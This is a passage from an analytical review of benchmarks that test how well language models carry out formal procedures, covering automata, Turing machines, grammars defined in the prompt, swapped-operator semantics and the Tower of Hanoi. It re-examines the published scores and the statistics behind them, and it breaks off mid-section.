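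Accuracy counts a task as correct only if every part of the answer is right. The pass ratio is the average share of parts that are right. On the palindrome task, a model that got only the number of steps wrong would score 0 for accuracy and 75% for pass ratio.

The model could also earn that 75% without simulating anything. "abba" is a palindrome, so the machine should accept it, and a machine that pairs off four letters will make two marks of each kind. Only the number of steps requires following the run. The pass ratio therefore gives credit for knowing what a machine is for. Accuracy is the better measure of execution, although a single mistake loses the point.

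The overall figures also seem too high. o3's scores at the five levels correspond to 8 correct answers out of 24, 6 of 29, 6 of 21, 7 of 28 and 5 of 23. That makes 32 out of 125, or 25.6%, but the published 27.8% is 32 divided by 115. The same discrepancy affects the other models that had a single attempt, as well as the pass ratio. Dividing by 125 gives o3 a pass ratio of about 52% and GPT-5 an accuracy of 18.4%. The ranking of the models stays the same.

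### Does difficulty follow the hierarchy?

The results reported by Dong and colleagues do not support their claim that performance is "strictly stratified" by level, with a cliff between context-free and context-sensitive languages. Accuracy falls at every step across the five task categories for only one of the twelve models, Qwen3-235B. GPT-5 did worst on deterministic context-free tasks and scored about three times as high on the hardest level. DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on regular tasks, which should be the easiest. Between nondeterministic context-free and context-sensitive tasks, where the cliff should be, o3 lost less than four points and GPT-5 gained two.

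GPT-5's 6.9% is only 2 tasks out of 29 and its 21.7% is 5 out of 23, so the difference could easily be chance, as could many of the drops that the paper treats as meaningful. The results do show a looser trend, with eleven of the twelve models doing better on regular tasks than on context-sensitive ones. The palindrome task is also hard to interpret by level, because its language is context-free but its machine is of the context-sensitive type. A model that fails the task does not necessarily find the language too hard.

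Results from another benchmark also suggest that the level matters less than the form of the task. In *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2025) had models simulate tag systems, which are as powerful as Turing machines. A tag system works on a row of symbols. At each step, it looks up the first symbol's rule, appends that rule's symbols to the row, and deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front. With the rule B → D and two deletions per step, B A E E C becomes E E C D.

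Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 94 of 100 such runs, each up to 30 steps long, without a mistake. It scored 8.7% on ChomskyBench's recursively enumerable tasks. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, but it probably matters that Wu and colleagues' prompt required the model to write out the row after every step. When they let ten runs continue for up to 1,000 steps, Gemini made its first mistake between steps 16 and 683.

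### Repeated attempts and running time

Dong and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V3.1 up to 32 attempts at each task. A single attempt was right 12.5% of the time. With a perfect verifier, which picks out a correct answer whenever there is one, accuracy rose to 17.8% with two attempts, 28.6% with eight and 39.1% with 32. Taking the most common of the 32 answers, which requires no verifier, gave 17.4%. For many tasks, then, the model found the right answer at least once but gave one particular wrong answer more often.

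The model failed 70 of the 115 tasks on all 32 attempts. If every task had the same 12.5% chance of success on each attempt, 32 attempts would solve almost 99% of them. Random slips in execution would explain why the model gets a task right only sometimes, but they are a less natural explanation for 32 failures in a row. The unsolved tasks may need too many steps, the model may have consistently misunderstood them, or the questions may be faulty.

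Each doubling of the number of attempts added about five percentage points, and Dong and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% would take more than 10,000 attempts. That assumes the trend continues for about ten more doublings, twice as many as they observed. They also report that a version of DeepSeek V3.1 with longer reasoning scored 13.9%, slightly better than the ordinary version. But this figure has the same problem as the other overall averages. Dividing by 125 gives 12.8%, which is practically no improvement.

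Ordinary programs solved every task in under a millisecond. The models' average times ranged from about 10 seconds (GPT-4o on deterministic context-free tasks) to about 6 minutes (Kimi K2 on context-sensitive ones), or roughly 10,000 to 350,000 times slower. The models' times include delays on the providers' servers, but these could explain only a small part of the gap. The gap is mainly an argument for giving models tools.

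### What the judge's scores measure

Dong and colleagues base their claim that models "understand formal specifications but fail in execution" on the difference between two scores in a separate analysis of wrong answers. DeepSeek V3.1 graded the responses of seven models, not including o3 or GPT-5, on a scale from 1 to 5. Five of the seven averaged above 4 for terminology, meaning whether the response interpreted states, transitions and acceptance correctly. The averages for applying the transition rules correctly ran from 2.96 to 3.98.

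The scores are poor evidence of whether a model understands the rules, because a low score for applying them can come from misunderstanding them or from making mistakes while following them. A model that takes "L" to mean "write an L" instead of "move left" will apply the rule wrongly, and so will a model that knows the meaning but loses its place on the tape. Using the right terms is also weak evidence of understanding when the prompt supplies them.

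The two scores may not be comparable, because the judge may be stricter about rules than about terminology. Grading some correct responses as well would have helped to settle this. If those also scored lower on rules, the gap would be weak evidence about why models fail. Models with high scores for terminology mostly had high scores for rules too, which could mean that the judge was responding to the general quality of the writing.

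There are also reasons to doubt this particular judge, DeepSeek V3.1. It was one of the seven models being graded, and it solved only about an eighth of the tasks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using models as judges, argues that a model's performance on a task may affect how validly it can judge others on that task. It also cites findings that such judges weight criteria unequally and score them inconsistently. Dong and colleagues report no comparison of DeepSeek's grades with human grades.

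A program could have tested the claim more directly by prompting the model with one configuration of the machine at a time for the next one, covering each rule in turn. If a model answered all of these correctly but failed on the full run, that would be good evidence that it understood the rules but made mistakes in carrying them out.

### Familiar and unfamiliar automata

In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge separately, with 50 factual questions about finite automata. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all of them correctly. The models then had to construct automata for given languages. These problems included 90 that the researchers had found online with their solutions and 180 that they had made up. There appear to be no published results for newer models.

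| Model | Factual questions | Familiar problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 84.2% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 89.5% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85.0% | 29.3% |

(None of the percentages for familiar problems corresponds to a whole number out of 90, so the scoring must have left out some problems or counted them differently.)

Shelat and colleagues wrote 60 of the new problems by hand, combining conditions that seldom occur together. For the other 120, they generated random automata and used Arden's theorem to work out the regular expression for each. The theorem solves equations between languages. If R = Q + RP, and P does not include the empty string, then R = QP*. In words, if every string in R is either a string of Q or a string of R followed by a string of P, then R consists of a string of Q followed by any number of strings of P. They applied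 the theorem to one state after another, which produced long nested expressions that are unlikely to appear in any textbook.

The researchers conclude that success on familiar problems mostly reflects memorisation. But many of the new problems are also larger. In their main example, the familiar language consists of strings of a's and b's whose third symbol from the end is a. The new one requires the fourth symbol from the end to be a and forbids "bb" anywhere before an a. All three models solved the familiar problem and failed the new one. The smallest correct automaton has 8 states for the familiar language and 17 for the new one, so the models may have failed because the new problem is larger.

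The results after hints also suggest that size matters. When a model got a new problem wrong, the researchers first gave it strings that its automaton misclassified, then a description of where the error was, and finally the exact error. All three models eventually solved every easy problem, but 39% to 54% of the difficult ones remained unsolved. All of these problems were new, so novelty alone cannot explain the difference.

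Another problem is that the models had little chance to work through the task. The prompts forbade any written explanation, and the models could output at most 4,000 tokens. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.1* lists "none" as the model's default reasoning effort, and Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* explains that the model does no reasoning at this setting. Shelat and colleagues turned on no special reasoning modes, so GPT-5.1 presumably had to start writing the finished automaton immediately. Even their "chain-of-thought" prompt told the models to think internally and output only the answer, so their finding that this prompt lowered accuracy doesn't show how written reasoning would affect it.

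The perfect scores on factual questions do not identify the cause of the results either, because a model can know what a finite automaton is without knowing how to build one. The results could reflect unfamiliarity with the problems, an incomplete grasp of the construction methods, or mistakes in carrying them out. To distinguish these causes, the researchers could compare performance on familiar and new problems whose smallest automata have the same number of states, and let the models write out their work.

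### One transition at a time

Giving models the procedure removes some of this uncertainty. In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) gave models seven instructions for carrying out one Turing machine transition: find the current state, read the symbol next to it, look up the matching rule, and so on. The models then simulated 116 randomly generated machines, one transition per message, and a program checked the tape after each transition. The machines needed between 8 and 128 transitions to finish, and a run ended at the first mistake. The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of which are from 2026.

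All four models' accuracy fell sharply after about 20 transitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its accuracy was below 25% from 60 transitions onward. A run counts as correct at transition 60 only if all 60 transitions were right, so a model that got each one right 97.7% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 25% of such runs. Lima and colleagues misread this measure when they describe the result as predicting a correct transition only about a quarter of the time.

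In one version of the experiment, the models saw the whole conversation so far, and in the other they saw only the instructions and the current tape at each transition. They did better overall with the full history, so the growing conversation does not seem to have caused the mistakes. Lima and colleagues suggest that earlier transitions served as worked examples.

The comparison between models is less reliable because the researchers left the reasoning settings at their defaults. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, lists the default for GPT-5.2 as no reasoning. That model might have got much further with reasoning turned on.

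A random machine is equally unfamiliar at every transition, and the instructions stay the same throughout. If a model carries out 20 transitions correctly and then fails, unfamiliarity or ignorance of the procedure can't easily explain the failure, but occasional mistakes in execution can. This experiment is therefore better evidence for Dong and colleagues' claim than the scores from their own judge.

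## RoboGrid: writing programs in a language defined in the prompt

In *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, Li, Chen and Yu (2026) had models write whole programs, whereas recognising a string takes only a yes or no and a ChomskyBench answer consists of a few values. Their benchmark, RoboGrid, puts the grammar of an invented programming language in the prompt, and the programs control a robot on a grid. AI agents face a similar problem when they send commands to other software in a format that the prompt defines, because one missing bracket can make a command fail.

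### One grammar, two vocabularies

The robot can move, turn and pick up objects. A program can also repeat commands or make them depend on what the robot is holding. Part of a grammar looks like this, where "stmt+" means one or more statements:

```
loop:        LOOP expr TIMES LBR stmt+ RBR
action_stmt: DO action END
stmt:        loop | if_stmt | action_stmt

Familiar words        Opaque tokens
LOOP:  "repeat"       LOOP:  "v_takv"
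TIMES: "times"        TIMES: "v_gqge"
DO:    "do"           DO:    "v_qnuc"
END:   "stop"         END:   "v_ojrp"
```

A loop contains statements, and a statement can be another loop, so loops can nest to any depth. In familiar words, a command to turn left three times is `repeat 3 times [ do turn left stop ]`. The opaque version starts with `v_takv 3 v_gqge [ v_qnuc`.

The grammar labels the opaque token v_takv as LOOP, which gives a clue to its meaning. Some such label is necessary because a grammar specifies which programs are allowed, not what they do. Li and colleagues, however, say that the opaque tokens remove every clue to meaning and force the model to rely on the grammar alone. The familiar vocabulary is also odd in some of the published examples, where "alt" means "or" and "plus_and" means "and". The "Natural" and "Alien" vocabularies therefore differ less than their names suggest.

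Models had three tasks. The first was to judge whether a program follows the grammar. This is recognition, as in RELIC, but here the invalid programs contain deliberate errors such as mismatched brackets. The second was to write a program that brings the robot to a given position with given objects. The third was to translate step-by-step English instructions into code, keeping the same nesting.

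### Parsing, effect and structure

The three measures for a translated instruction are whether the program parses under the grammar, whether it leaves the robot in the same final state as the reference program, and whether its parse tree has the same structure as the reference program's. Each measure is stricter than the one before. The table shows four ways a model might write the loop for the instruction to turn left ((4 times 4) plus 3) times.

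| Start of the loop | Parses | Right effect | Same structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `repeat ((4 times 4) plus 3) times` | no | no | no |
| `repeat ((4 * 4) * 3) times` | yes | no | no |
| `repeat 19 times` | yes | yes | no |
| `repeat ((4 * 4) + 3) times` | yes | yes | yes |

The first version copies English words where the grammar requires symbols. The second makes 48 quarter turns instead of 19, so the robot ends up facing its original direction. The third makes the right number of turns but replaces the sum with its result. Li and colleagues published failures of all three kinds.

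Because the measures are nested, the differences between them show where programs fail. DeepSeek-V3.2's programs parsed in 68.5% of cases, had the right effect in 60.0% and matched the reference structure in 39.5%. So 31.5% broke the grammar, 8.5% parsed but had the wrong effect, and 20.5% had the right effect but a different structure from the reference.

### Results at depth 10

The main experiment used opaque tokens, 200 problems per task and programs nested up to ten levels deep. The prompt included an instruction to write a chain of thought but no worked examples. The table gives results in percent for seven of the ten models.

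| Model | Judging programs | Reaching a goal | Instructions: parses | Instructions: right effect | Instructions: same structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.0 | 96.5 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.5 | 90.0 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 6.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 65.0 | 68.5 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.0 | 76.5 | 40.0 | 34.5 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 60.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
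| Mimo-V2-flash | 79.5 | 54.0 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 70.0 | 71.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

When translating instructions, the other three (two smaller Qwen3 models and MiniMax M2.1) wrote programs that parsed less than 10% of the time. There seem to be no published results for newer models.

The high scores for reaching a goal are weak evidence that models can handle nesting. In the published example, the robot starts at (0, 0) facing north and has to finish at (0, 46) facing west, which takes only one move and one turn. The goal may come from a program with ten levels of loops, but the model doesn't need any of them to reach it.

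For eight of the ten models, more than half of the programs they wrote failed to parse, and only GPT-5-mini failed more often on structure than on syntax. Most of the models therefore don't fit Li and colleagues' summary that models often keep to the surface syntax but lose the structure underneath. Qwen3-235B judged 92.0% of programs correctly but followed the grammar in only 40.0% of its own, so a model that can check programs against the rules may still often fail to write valid ones.

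GPT-5.2 did worse than the smaller GPT-5-mini on everything except structure. The paper cites this as evidence that larger models are not consistently better. But it reports no reasoning settings, and GPT-5.2 does no reasoning by default, according to the OpenAI forum thread mentioned earlier. The prompt's request for a chain of thought may have only partly made up for the lack of reasoning.

### Different structure, same effect

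GPT-5-mini's structure score was only 6.0%, probably because it simplified the programs. A deeply nested program can contain many sums and conditions, and replacing just one with an equivalent is enough to fail the structure test. Li and colleagues call the result a "severe semantic collapse", but 93% of the model's programs that parsed had the right effect, a higher share than for DeepSeek-V3.2. That would be unlikely if GPT-5-mini had lost track of the instructions.

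Simplifying is still a mistake, because the prompt asked for code whose structure exactly matches the nesting of the instructions. It also makes the code harder to edit, since someone who later wants to change a 4 in ((4 * 4) + 3) will find only 19. But it breaks only one instruction, about form, and a user who just wants the robot to end up in the right place would not notice.

The effect measure, by contrast, is too lenient. It runs each program from a single starting state, so it doesn't detect errors in branches that the robot never enters. One of the published depth-10 samples has several loops around a loop that runs zero times, and a model could leave out that whole block without changing the result. In the example above, `repeat 3 times` would also pass, because 19 quarter turns and 3 quarter turns leave the robot facing the same way.

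GPT-5-mini's true rate of faithful translation therefore lies between 6.0% and 60.5%. Two changes to the scoring would narrow this range. A program could compute all constant sums and flatten chains of "and" and "or" in both versions before comparing their structure. It could also run both versions from many starting states, including some where the robot already holds objects.

### Deeper programs are also longer

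To see how depth affects performance, Li and colleagues varied the maximum nesting for one model, Mimo-V2-flash, on the instruction task.

| Maximum depth | Parses | Same structure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.0% | 39.0% |
| 10 | 21.5% | 9.0% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 0.5% |

At depth 2, nearly every program that parsed also had the right structure. At depth 20, only one in twenty did. (If each setting used 200 problems, as in the main experiment, that is a single program out of 20.) The parse rate roughly halves between depths 2 and 10 and halves again between 10 and 20, a loss of about 8% of the remaining programs with each extra level. The paper describes the decline as sharp and non-linear, but this pattern is what we would expect if each level brought a similar risk of a mistake. It does not suggest a particular depth at which the model starts to fail.

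The cause may be program length rather than depth. The generator fills each block with one or more statements, so programs with more levels tend to be longer, which creates more chances for error. Length could also explain the effect of "else" branches. Removing them raised the structure score at depth 10 from 9.0% to 15.0%, while adding one to every condition lowered the parse rate from 21.5% to 13.0%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of tracking several paths, but extra branches also add code. Comparing flat and deeply nested programs with the same number of statements would separate the effects of depth and length.

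Mimo-V2-flash did better when it reasoned in writing. At depth 2, 42.0% of its programs parsed with a chain of thought and 9.5% without one. Adding up to five worked examples made almost no difference at depth 10.

### Do models depend on familiar words?

The same model also received the depth-10 problems in familiar words. Its parse rate rose from 21.5% to 24.5%, right effects from 17.5% to 21.5%, and structure matches from 9.0% to 10.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that this "confirms" that models guess what a program does from familiar keywords instead of working it out from the grammar.

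The evidence that the model depends on familiar keywords is weak. With 200 problems, a rise from 9.0% to 10.5% is only three more programs, and each of the three differences is about the size of its standard error. Nesting sums and conditions more deeply had a larger effect, cutting structure matches from 9.0% to 4.0%. The paper also attributes the low structure scores of all ten models to opaque tokens, but nine of them were never tested on the familiar version. The model may still depend on keywords, especially since the labels in the grammar may have helped it with the opaque version. A proper test requires rules that differ more from the patterns the model learned in training.

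### Programs whose symbols change meaning

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) created such a contrast by changing the meaning of familiar symbols. Its benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small language that looks like C. The prompt contains the syntax, a program, a complete set of formal rules for running it, and an instruction to use only those rules. In the main task, the model must give the final value of every variable.

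The rules come in three versions. The ordinary version gives every symbol its usual meaning. In the swapped version, pairs of operators exchange meanings. For example, plus means minus, "less than" means "greater than", and "and" means "or", so `x = 5 + 2` sets x to 3. The third version replaces operators and keywords with symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have hardly ever seen. In Shelat and colleagues' comparison of familiar and unseen automata, the unseen problems were often also larger. Swapping symbols avoids this confound because the program stays the same size.

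Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked that the models could read the notation. Each question gave a rule and five English descriptions, or a description and five rules, and the model had to pick the match. Most of the eleven models scored close to 100%, even with swapped or new symbols. Matching is easier than explaining a rule unaided, but these scores make it unlikely that the models failed the main task because they could not read the rules.

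The table shows the percentage accuracy of six models on 162 short programs that people adapted from coding exercises. The rules were written in small-step semantics, a notation in which each rule covers one tiny step, such as looking up a variable.

| Model | No rules in the prompt | Ordinary rules | Swapped symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
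| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| GPT-4o-mini with chain of thought | 68 | 65 | 3 | 27 |

The scores under ordinary rules are no evidence that a model used the rules, since GPT-5-mini got everything right without them. The swapped version is much more informative. QwQ 32B fell from 98% to 7% on programs that were no longer than before and in notation it could read. The prompt also included a worked example with an addition, which under swapped rules presumably showed "10 - 23" giving 33. For this model and several others, the obvious explanation is that they read the symbols with their usual meanings out of habit. Running every program under the usual meanings too, and counting how many of the wrong answers match those results, would test this directly.

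Still, "lean on priors" is too broad a description of language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only one point when the symbols were swapped. Notation also mattered a great deal. With swapped symbols, QwQ 32B's score rose from 7% to 71% when the rules were written in the K framework, a notation with fewer and larger steps, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. A model that can set aside the usual meaning of plus in one notation but not in another is not simply ignoring the rules it receives. The experiment does not explain why notation matters so much.

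New symbols lowered accuracy less than swapped ones, perhaps partly because a model can guess what they mean. If a loop ends with n becoming "n ? 1", then "?" is probably a plus sign. A good score with new symbols is therefore weaker evidence of rule-following than a good score with swapped ones. The rare script also raised the median program length from 81 to 142 tokens, which could have lowered accuracy. When Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced it with symbols of one token each, GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse, so length does not seem to be the reason. They ran this check only on GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy was already very low.

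#### Longer programs and full traces

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with long programs. The hardest set consists of randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines. With small-step rules, Gemini scored 69% under ordinary meanings, 39% under swapped ones and 47% with new symbols. GPT-5-mini scored 55%, 17% and 23%. Gemini could evidently follow the swapped rules, since it did so almost perfectly on short programs. Over hundreds of lines, however, reverting to the usual meaning even once may be enough to make the answer wrong.

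In another task, models had to write out every rule they applied and the value of every variable after each step. Only four of the eleven models got any of the short programs completely right. Under small-step rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32% with ordinary meanings and 35% with swapped ones, and GPT-5-mini scored 17% and 15%. Swapping the symbols hardly changed the scores, so remembered meanings can't be the main obstacle here.

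GPT-5-mini's results on the two benchmarks are similar. Its RoboGrid programs had the right effect but rarely the required structure. On the other benchmark, it predicted the final values correctly for every short program under ordinary rules but rarely produced the exact sequence of steps. In both cases, the model scored far higher on outcome than on exact form, and neither score alone shows whether it understood the rules.

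### A simpler question about the same language

A later paper from the same group, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), removes the need for long answers. The model only has to predict whether a program runs without an error and, if it doesn't, which rule it violates. Each of 491 valid programs has five faulty versions, which contain a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, an undeclared variable, or a "break" or "continue" command outside a loop.

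This time new symbols lowered accuracy more than swapped ones did. On the short programs, the median drop was 32 points with new symbols and 19 with swapped ones. The reason may be that a model has to recognise "break" and the loop around it to spot a misplaced "break". The new symbols replace these keywords, while swapping leaves them alone. Marinov and colleagues did find that errors involving these two commands became especially hard to identify with new symbols. Which change lowers accuracy more therefore depends on which symbols the question is about, so neither can serve as a general measure of how much a model relies on memory.

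The results for the best models also suggest that swapping the symbols caused a fairly narrow range of errors. With small-step rules, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B fell from 98% to 71%, and Ministral 3 14B with a chain of thought fell from 99% to 78%. Under swapped rules, `3045 * 0` is a division by zero, but a model that reads it as multiplication will miss the error. Divisions by zero make up one sixth of the test, so a model that missed all of them and got everything else right would score 83%. Much of the loss could therefore come from these cases, and Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on them fell when the symbols were swapped.

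The scoring is strict here too. In one five-line program, the DeepSeek model identified a remainder after division by zero, but its answer counted as wrong because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. The study dates from autumn 2026 but covers only open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. Neither it nor PLSemanticsBench includes any of the leading models of 2026, and nobody seems to have published results for them on either test.

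## Puzzles and arithmetic with the procedure supplied

In most of the tests above, a model could fail because it did not know a suitable method. Lima and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their models instructions for each Turing machine transition. Other researchers have supplied the procedure for puzzles and arithmetic, or have chosen a task so simple that every model can describe the method. A model that still fails has a knowledge–execution gap, meaning that it can state a correct procedure but cannot carry it out reliably. The cause of the gap is much less clear.

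### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known of these experiments comes from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size the researchers could increase step by step.

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
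| Checker Jumping | swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding and jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
| Blocks World | rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

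The standard method for moving n disks in the Tower of Hanoi is to move the upper n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, then the n − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, a smaller distilled version of R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at medium and high effort. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program replayed the proposed moves and accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal, even if it was longer than necessary.

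On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest ones, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero, which Shojaee and colleagues call a collapse. For the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks.

Near the collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most of their token budget was unused. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. This drop resembles the "quiet quitting" that Petty and colleagues reported for grammar recognition in the same month. Claude's written reasoning also changed with puzzle size. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually found the correct solution late, after several wrong ones.

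Shojaee and colleagues then put an algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles and found that the models collapsed at about the same sizes as before. They found this surprising, because following a method should take less work than finding one. But for the Tower of Hanoi, we would expect this result if the models already knew the method, and they probably did, since the recursive solution appears in many textbooks. The experiment makes it unlikely that the models failed because they did not know the method, but it provides little evidence about the actual cause.

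The Checker Jumping result was supposed to address this point, since that puzzle's solution is less familiar. But the pseudocode in the prompt is a search that tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model that follows it still has to find the solution, so the experiment is a poor test of whether models can execute a known plan.

### Small errors over many moves

A model could fail at long puzzles simply because it occasionally makes a mistake. Suppose that it gets each step right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that it never corrects one. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to one half gives the length at which it has even odds of success:

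n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 steps for p = 0.999. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the achievable length about ten times greater, although single-step accuracy rises by less than one percentage point. The table applies the formula to the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
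| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

If the error rate per move is constant, adding a disk roughly squares the probability of success, because it doubles the number of moves. The success rate can therefore fall steeply as disks are added even if the error rate never changes. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate, it would solve 43% of seven-disk puzzles and 3% of nine-disk puzzles, and a 3% success rate could easily produce no successes in 25 attempts. The steep fall alone is therefore not evidence that the model's reasoning changes at a particular size.

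The position of the first mistake is harder to reconcile with a constant error rate, which predicts that the first mistake should come no earlier in a longer puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50. The samples are small, but they suggest that the model was less reliable on larger puzzles from the start.

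Shojaee and colleagues offer another argument against accumulated errors. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always chooses the most likely token, and it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. They conclude that random sampling is not the main cause. But a model still makes mistakes at temperature zero whenever its most likely next move is wrong. The test also has little statistical power. Each number of disks has only one starting position, so repeated runs at temperature zero are practically copies of a single attempt. A model that succeeds 18% of the time with sampling would often fail in a single attempt.

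*BeyondBench* (2025), a collection of generated reasoning problems, includes an attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model, at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. The first 22 moves are correct. At move 23, the model places disk 5 on the smaller disk 3, although the correct move is to move disk 1. The response continues for 40 more moves and declares the puzzle solved at move 63, which is the number of moves required for six disks; seven disks require 127. An error like this invalidates every later move unless the model detects it and backtracks.

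### The objections and the re-tests

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Claude Opus largely wrote. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Lawsen later said that he had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. Several of its arguments can still be checked independently, and some held up better than others.

#### Output limits

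Lawsen argued that a model may fail because the list of moves does not fit in its response. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for up to 12 disks. Eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, so the limit cannot explain a collapse at that size. Lawsen conceded this in a corrected version and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. Someone who repeated the experiment had seen a model cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end, which a shortened list would not explain, but they removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

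Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. The model made ten attempts at each size and still failed at about eight disks. They conclude that the puzzle's structure is too complex for the model. But splitting the solution across prompts does not reduce the total number of moves, and a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would still complete only about 8% of eight-disk puzzles. The experiment is therefore evidence against the output-limit explanation, but accumulated errors could still be the cause.

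In another version, two copies of Gemini took turns proposing moves. They did worse, failing from four disks onward. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. They used many tokens in the process, so in this case the model failed without reducing its effort.

#### Impossible crossings

Lawsen's second objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and the original study counted the models' failures on these puzzles as errors. Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles from the revised version, but they point out that most models already failed with three pairs, which needs only 11 crossings. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that n pairs and a boat can be arranged on the two banks in 2²ⁿ⁺¹ ways, which is only 128 for three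 pairs, including some that break the rules. Removing the unsolvable puzzles corrects the results for large sizes but does not explain the failures on small ones.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable crossings and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. The solution has 197 crossings but requires almost no planning. Two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and these two crossings repeat until everyone is across. No actor ever leaves their own agent, so the safety rule is never broken. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where this pattern doesn't work.

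The long crossing is still useful evidence about execution. Gemini wrote nearly 200 correct moves in a row when each one followed a simple repeating pattern, but it failed at the Tower of Hanoi with 255 moves. Accuracy per move evidently depends on the task, so the number of moves alone does not determine whether a model succeeds.

#### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks, a list of 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy, with responses of under 5,000 tokens, but he ran only a few trials.

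The result makes it very likely that the models knew the algorithm. It does not show that they could carry it out, since a computer would run the program, which is just as short for 15 disks as for three. Lawsen infers that the models' reasoning was intact and that Shojaee and colleagues had measured their ability to type out the moves. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to measure step-by-step reasoning. The two results are compatible, and together they are a fairly clear example of a knowledge–execution gap.

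Lawsen also objected to the Blocks World test because its prompt asks for the shortest solution, which can be very hard to find, while its scoring accepts any solution. Models that took the prompt literally may have done unnecessary work.

These puzzle results all describe models from the first half of 2025, so they don't establish the limits of models released since.

### Are the errors independent?

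The formula pⁿ assumes that a mistake at one step does not affect the next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

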